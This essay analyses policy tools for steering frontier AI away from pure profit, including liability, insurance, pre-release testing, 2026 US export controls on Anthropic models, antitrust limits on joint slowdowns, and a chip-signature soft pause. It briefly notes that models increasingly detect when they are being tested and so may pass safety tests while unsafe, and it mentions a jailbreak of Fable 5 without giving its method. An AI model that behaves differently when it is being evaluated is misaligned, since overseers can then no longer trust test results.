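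Suppose a board is deciding whether to delay a model for six months. The delay would cost shareholders $5 billion and prevent an expected $8 billion of harm to other people. Directors who care about both groups equally would delay, but those who give harm to outsiders half as much weight would count it as $4 billion and release the model. Under Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations, either decision would probably be safe from legal challenge if the directors had considered the question properly. Anthropic's directors are bound by these rules, so they must consider the public, but nobody can make them choose the delay.

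OpenAI's charter goes further on paper, because its directors must ignore the $5 billion if the delay concerns safety or security. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model amid security concerns, according to CNA. A board obeying the charter would do that, but an ordinary company might do the same for fear of lawsuits and embarrassment.

The obligation also leaves room for interpretation. The directors will usually be the first to decide whether a question concerns safety or is merely commercial. They could use Anthropic's argument for competing and say that releasing the model serves the mission. A director who believes this can follow the charter faithfully and still make the most profitable decision.

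A legal obligation is worth more if someone outside the company can examine and challenge the directors' reasoning. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's foundation because it is a charity. Anthropic was never a charity, and only the company itself and large, long-standing shareholders can enforce its trust agreement. Anthropic's structure gives its founders and trustees unusual freedom to give up money for safety, but if they stop being willing to do so, it gives members of the public who are put at risk no right to object.

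## Ways of steering AI other than profit, and how they fail

Profit is a poor guide to the direction of AI only if some other guide would do better. Governments can let companies seek profit but change what is profitable, through liability, insurance, required testing or public payment for defensive technology. Or they can replace profit as the guide for some decisions, by making companies publish their models, letting competitors agree on limits, developing AI themselves or banning some of it. Officials need less knowledge to change what is profitable than to replace profit, because companies still choose the projects, but a company has little reason to respond to a cost it will never have to pay.

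### Liability for harm

Under liability rules, whoever causes harm must compensate the victims. This is Buterin's first choice for regulating AI in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a translation of his essay "d/acc: one year later". He prefers it because legislators don't have to predict which models will be dangerous.

His example of a rule that went out of date is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests for models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained its V3 model for about $6 million, and developers of other new models moved much of the computing from training to use, so training cost was becoming a poor measure of what a model could do. Courts don't need such a measure when they judge harm that has already happened.

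Legislators still have to decide who pays when AI causes harm. If a clinic uses a booking assistant that a software firm built on OpenAI's model, the clinic is the user, the firm is the deployer and OpenAI is the developer. Buterin thinks making users liable gives the best incentives, because they decide what the AI does and would prefer tools that stay under their control. He also worries that if developers are liable, they will keep their models closed, monitor their customers and refuse to serve whole countries. But many users couldn't pay for a large accident, so he accepts that deployers and developers should be liable too.

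He also suggests making people liable if an AI takes over their equipment and uses it in a catastrophic attack. Everyone who runs a data centre or a laboratory would then have a reason to secure it. The rule would be harsh on a small hospital whose computers a sophisticated AI had broken into, and the hospital couldn't pay much anyway.

Liability has the same main weakness as the threat of bankruptcy, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. Take a company worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, whose AI system has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. If the disaster did $100 trillion of harm, the company would face less than 2% of the risk it creates, but its share is larger for smaller disasters:

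| Harm if the disaster happens | Expected harm | Company's expected loss | Share of the risk the company faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.75 billion | 17.5% |
| $100 trillion | $100 billion | $1.75 billion | 1.75% |

Suppose the company could remove the risk by spending $5 billion. It would refuse in all three cases. Refusing is right for society in the first row, where the precaution costs more than the harm it prevents, but wrong in the other two.

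Liability therefore clearly improves on profit alone for harms that victims can trace to a company and that the company could pay for. It does little about the disasters that worry Buterin most. He also notes that it doesn't restrain militaries, which are hard to sue.

### Insurance as a private regulator

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if it couldn't pay what a court might order. One remedy is to require insurance, so that the company pays for the risk in advance.

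Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer expects to lose only $500 million. A precaution that costs $1 billion a year and halves the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $250 million to the developer. If the law required $500 billion of insurance, a fair premium would be $5 billion, and the precaution would reduce it by $2.5 billion, so the developer would take the precaution.

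This works only if the insurer can tell that the developer has become safer. If the premium stays the same whatever the developer does, the developer gains nothing from being careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting customers, refusing to cover careless ones and making them pay part of each loss. Some have also funded safety research or lobbied for stricter rules. But others have set premiums too low to win business, or encouraged customers to complete safety checklists that changed nothing.

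Trout concludes that insurance can do the most good where an accident would be catastrophic and would mainly hurt people who aren't customers, since markets already give customers some protection. For frontier AI, he recommends requiring only a few large developers to insure against the catastrophic harms that ordinary policies exclude. A single specialised insurer would provide the cover, ideally a mutual owned by the companies it insures.

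A single insurer has no competitor to undercut, and the members of a mutual have reason to watch one another because they share the cost of accidents. Trout would forbid pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because that company would be insuring itself with its own money. He doesn't expect the right kind of insurer to appear unless governments require it, and he thinks a broad requirement with shallow cover would be worse than a narrow one.

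An insurer can go bankrupt too. If it can pay at most $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of disaster justifies a premium of about $1 billion whether the disaster would cost $1 trillion or $100 trillion. It would charge nothing extra for the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Insurance could make companies much more careful about an AI accident on the scale of a nuclear meltdown, but it would do almost as little as liability to make them guard against the very worst disasters.

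### Tests before release

If a company can't sell a model until it passes a safety test, safety affects revenue straight away. Suppose a new model would bring in $50 million a day, and fixing a fault found in testing takes 60 days. Failing the test would cost the company $3 billion in sales within two months, which is more than its expected loss of $1.75 billion from a $100 trillion disaster.

Safety tests give companies an incentive to pass, but an unsafe model can pass too, particularly as models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Testing also takes up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If it costs $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $50 billion spends 0.04% of that revenue, while one with $50 million spends 40%.

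Large companies may therefore welcome the rule. In June 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release, along with independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributes OpenAI's position to both genuine concern about safety and commercial interest, since required reviews would favour well-funded companies and could keep cheap Chinese models out of the American market. These mixed motives don't make the proposal bad. Legislators could protect small developers by testing only the most capable models, though they would need a better measure of capability than training cost, which SB 1047 used.

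Government also needs people who can run the tests. thezvi reports in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants the government to accredit private organisations that would work inside AI companies and call in the authorities when a company falls short. These organisations could probably hire faster than a federal agency. They would need protection from the companies they inspect, so that strict inspectors don't lose work to lenient ones.

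### American control of model releases in 2026

The United States began to restrict model releases in the summer of 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of security flaws. President Trump signed an order on June 2 asking companies to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before anyone else outside the company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the National Security Agency would help build a classified test to decide which models qualified. The scheme was voluntary and the order ruled out licensing, but within weeks the government was deciding who could use new models.

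| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic disables both |
| June 26 | The department lets selected organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| June 30 | The department lifts its controls on both Anthropic models |
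| July 8 | Axios reports that the government has cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch |
| August | Officials finish the testing framework but don't publish it |

The Commerce Department used its power over exports, acting through a private letter. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic needed permission before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use the models anywhere. The government's reason was that a partner had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

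The controls got results faster than any lawsuit or insurance policy would have. Officials stopped two models with one letter, and 18 days later Anthropic had promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. Hashim, in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, argues that it was good that the government acted at all, but frustrating that it had no defined standard for what made a model safe to release.

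Without a published standard, a developer doesn't know which safety work will get its model approved, and may do better to spend the money on good relations with officials. The order also contains no criteria for choosing the partners who get early access (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*, 2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) could not establish which models it covered or who had access to it. Large companies had an advantage because open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026).

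Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a safety decision from a political one. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's use of Claude. Conner had earlier written a critique, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. He accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that a president could use the same power to hold back one company's model and allow the release of a rival's, and nobody outside would know why. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute had warned of much the same thing when Trump signed the order.

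According to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, Amazon was the partner that reported the jailbreak. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and competes with it, but there is no evidence that it wanted to hurt the company. Still, when regulators know less than companies do, they depend on companies for warnings, and the companies best able to warn them are often competitors.

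The administration disputes that it licenses models. A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve companies' releases, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Altman's message to his staff, quoted by Hashim, that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for GPT-5.6.

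Congress could fix some of these faults. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the detailed tests classified but publishing a threshold, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Conner wants a law that gives the president temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Neither change would help officials judge how safe a model is, but companies could at least challenge a decision that had nothing to do with safety.

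### Public payment for defensive technology

Penalties and tests don't help with useful work that customers won't pay enough for, like the disease prevention project in the earlier example. Governments or donors have to fund that work.

The June order contains a modest version of this. Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that would work with AI companies to find software flaws and distribute fixes, including to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. These organisations hold data and run services that many people depend on, but they can't afford much protection. The order also directs federal grants to companies that use AI to detect flaws.

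Buterin takes seriously the criticisms of public funding that governments have often used public goods as an excuse for heavy central planning, and that funders tend to reward projects that sound good or whose founders know the right people. A company that sells a useless product eventually runs out of customers, but a grant recipient can survive for years on good reports. Paying for results helps when officials can count them, but if the government paid for each flaw repaired, companies would look for thousands of trivial flaws before attempting one difficult repair.

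Some defensive work also helps attackers. A model that helps a hospital find security flaws can also help a thief find them, so the government has to control who gets the tool as well as fund it. Grants for defence also don't make dangerous projects less profitable. If AI companies keep spending far more on general capabilities than governments spend on protection, public funding will change the direction of AI only slightly.

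### Making companies publish their models

Governments could instead reduce the profit from frontier models by requiring developers to publish them. Anyone could then run a model, and competition would push its price down towards the cost of running it. Buterin raised the idea in 2023 and also hoped it would give people more equal access.

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the Commerce Department's letter would have achieved almost nothing, because everyone who had downloaded the model could have kept using it. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to remove its safeguards.

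The limited release of Mythos shows how a delay can help defenders. About 50 organisations had the model at first, and by June Anthropic was expanding access to about 200. If Anthropic had published the model in April, attackers and defenders would have started together, which favours attackers because they need only one unpatched computer, while defenders have to patch them all.

One compromise would be to require companies to publish their models after a year or two, much as a patent expires. Companies would keep some reward for developing a model, and defenders would get time to prepare. That could work fairly well for software flaws, which people can repair. It would be much riskier for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because a year might not be enough to produce a defence.

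### Agreements between competitors

Companies might slow down or raise their standards together if each could be sure that the others would too. They already cooperate a little through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that pays for safety research and helps its members share information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes closer cooperation, in which companies could test each other's models, share reports of accidents and near misses, share computing power for safety work, or agree to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold.

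Competition law is an obstacle to safety agreements between companies because these agreements can look like cartels. If four companies agree to delay their next models by six months, their customers keep paying $20 a month for an older product, just as they would if the companies had agreed to save money on research. Sharing test methods is easier to defend because it doesn't limit what anyone sells.

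On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued all four companies, claiming that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* (2026).

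The plaintiffs' lawyer says AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control it. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. But senior employees of several AI companies had signed a statement in July describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". On the plaintiffs' reading, the law permits only unilateral slowdowns, which are the hardest kind for companies to make.

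To remove the obstacle, Felstead proposes legislation modelled on existing rules for joint research, or official guidance on what companies may discuss. Until 2024, the US competition authorities had joint guidelines that recognised the benefits of cooperation between competitors. Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter companies from cooperating, even if a court would eventually approve what they did.

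Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for conversations about safety. Altman said the companies could start work without one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (2026). A waiver would also be risky, because companies that meet to discuss safety could discuss prices too, or set standards that only they can satisfy.

On December 3, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss the administration's own AI accord with companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. These steps are useful, and their dates are unusually firm. But each company will hire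 its own auditor, as banks once chose their credit rating agencies, and none of the reported commitments would slow any of them down.

### Government development

A government could also build frontier AI itself, as the United States built the atomic bomb. The managers of a public project wouldn't need to please investors or release a model to pay for the next one. If theirs were the only project in the country, they wouldn't have to race domestic competitors. Some people who worry about AI have gone further and proposed a single international consortium.

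But governments race too. When the companies proposed their slowdown, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". A Chinese state newspaper noted that Amodei also wanted to widen the American lead over China, and compared the plan to a club that had written its rules before announcing the guest list. A state project might have a strong military reason to hurry even if it had little commercial reason to.

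Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should gain a decisive lead and then make China accept limits on its computing power. Buterin thinks this strategy could combine the dangers of competition with those of concentrated power. He also points out that militaries have taken terrible risks and made mistakes in biological research. A company that had a serious accident might face lawsuits, regulators and journalists, but a secret military project could avoid all of them.

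In 2023 Buterin asked his followers whether they would rather see advanced AI monopolised by one group with a ten-year head start or delayed by ten years for everybody. He ran nine polls across three platforms, naming a company, a government or an international body as the monopolist. A majority chose the delay in all nine, and by at least two to one in seven.

People who answer Buterin's polls are probably more suspicious of central power than the general public, and running nine polls of similar people doesn't remove that bias. This is a bigger problem than the small samples, which Buterin acknowledges. Even with only 100 voters chosen at random, a two-to-one result would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The polls also didn't offer the option of several companies competing for profit, which is what we have now. They are some evidence that a monopoly would struggle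 to win public trust, whoever ran it, but they don't show whether people would prefer a ten-year delay to the present race.

### Bans and a worldwide soft pause

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent AI. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

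As the title of Reason's article suggests, defining superintelligence is a serious difficulty. Nobody has built one, so legislators have to ban the signs that one is near. A ban based on broad signs would cover useful products that people already have, but with narrow signs, developers may reach superintelligence by a route the law doesn't cover. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. This target is clearer, but AI already helps with much of the ordinary work of AI research, so a court would still have to decide how much help to allow.

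The bill has not become law. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both houses, or 290 and 67 votes if everybody votes. A president who calls the danger a hoax could therefore block a ban unless a good number of Republicans supported it. An American ban also wouldn't bind China.

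Buterin would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years in an emergency, but only if he were convinced that liability wasn't enough. He calls this a "soft" pause because it would leave laptops and other consumer devices alone. He thinks even a year would be valuable, since people work much harder on a problem when they believe they are in a crisis.

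In the most developed version, every industrial AI chip would contain a small security component. The chip would keep working only if it received new signatures each week from three major international institutions, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would work for all chips or for none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army or a favoured company, as it could with an ordinary law.

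The same feature makes mistakes serious, because any one institution could stop the world's AI data centres by not signing, whether because of a political quarrel or a technical fault. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental shutdown in a year would be 79%. To bring this below 2%, each would have to fail less than about once in 10,000 weeks. The institutions could issue signatures a few weeks ahead to allow for faults, but a pause would then take longer to begin.

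Governments would also have to accept the component in their own military data centres, and today's chips don't have it. A two-year pause would be worth much less if everybody spent it waiting instead of building defences.

### Lobbying and the shortage of independent experts

Companies that want to maximise profit have good reason to influence any rules meant to replace or correct the profit motive. The June order is an example. Its first draft gave the government 90 days with each model, and thezvi writes that Trump cancelled the signing after David Sacks, Elon Musk and others lobbied against it. The following week, Trump signed a version with 30 days. Lobbying may have helped weaken the order but didn't stop it, probably because Mythos had made doing nothing hard to defend.

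Chip exports are a clearer case. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China largely for military reasons. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. The approvals included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

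Companies also employ many of the people who could advise a regulator. In the same newsletter as Hashim's article, Celia Ford compares this to the revolving door between government agencies and the industries they police. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much as a typical American professor of economics, philosophy or political science. Anton Korinek, who with Stiglitz developed the case for steering technology towards workers' interests, is among the economists who recently left universities for AI companies. Such people may do more good inside a company, where they can see how its models work and influence its decisions. But governments then have fewer independent people to ask whether the company is right.

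Lobbyists have the most influence when officials decide case by case, as they do with export licences and early access to models. They have less influence over a published rule that applies to everyone once it has passed, and they would have almost none over Buterin's all-or-nothing signatures. But such rules are also the hardest to correct when the technology changes, as it did within months of SB 1047.
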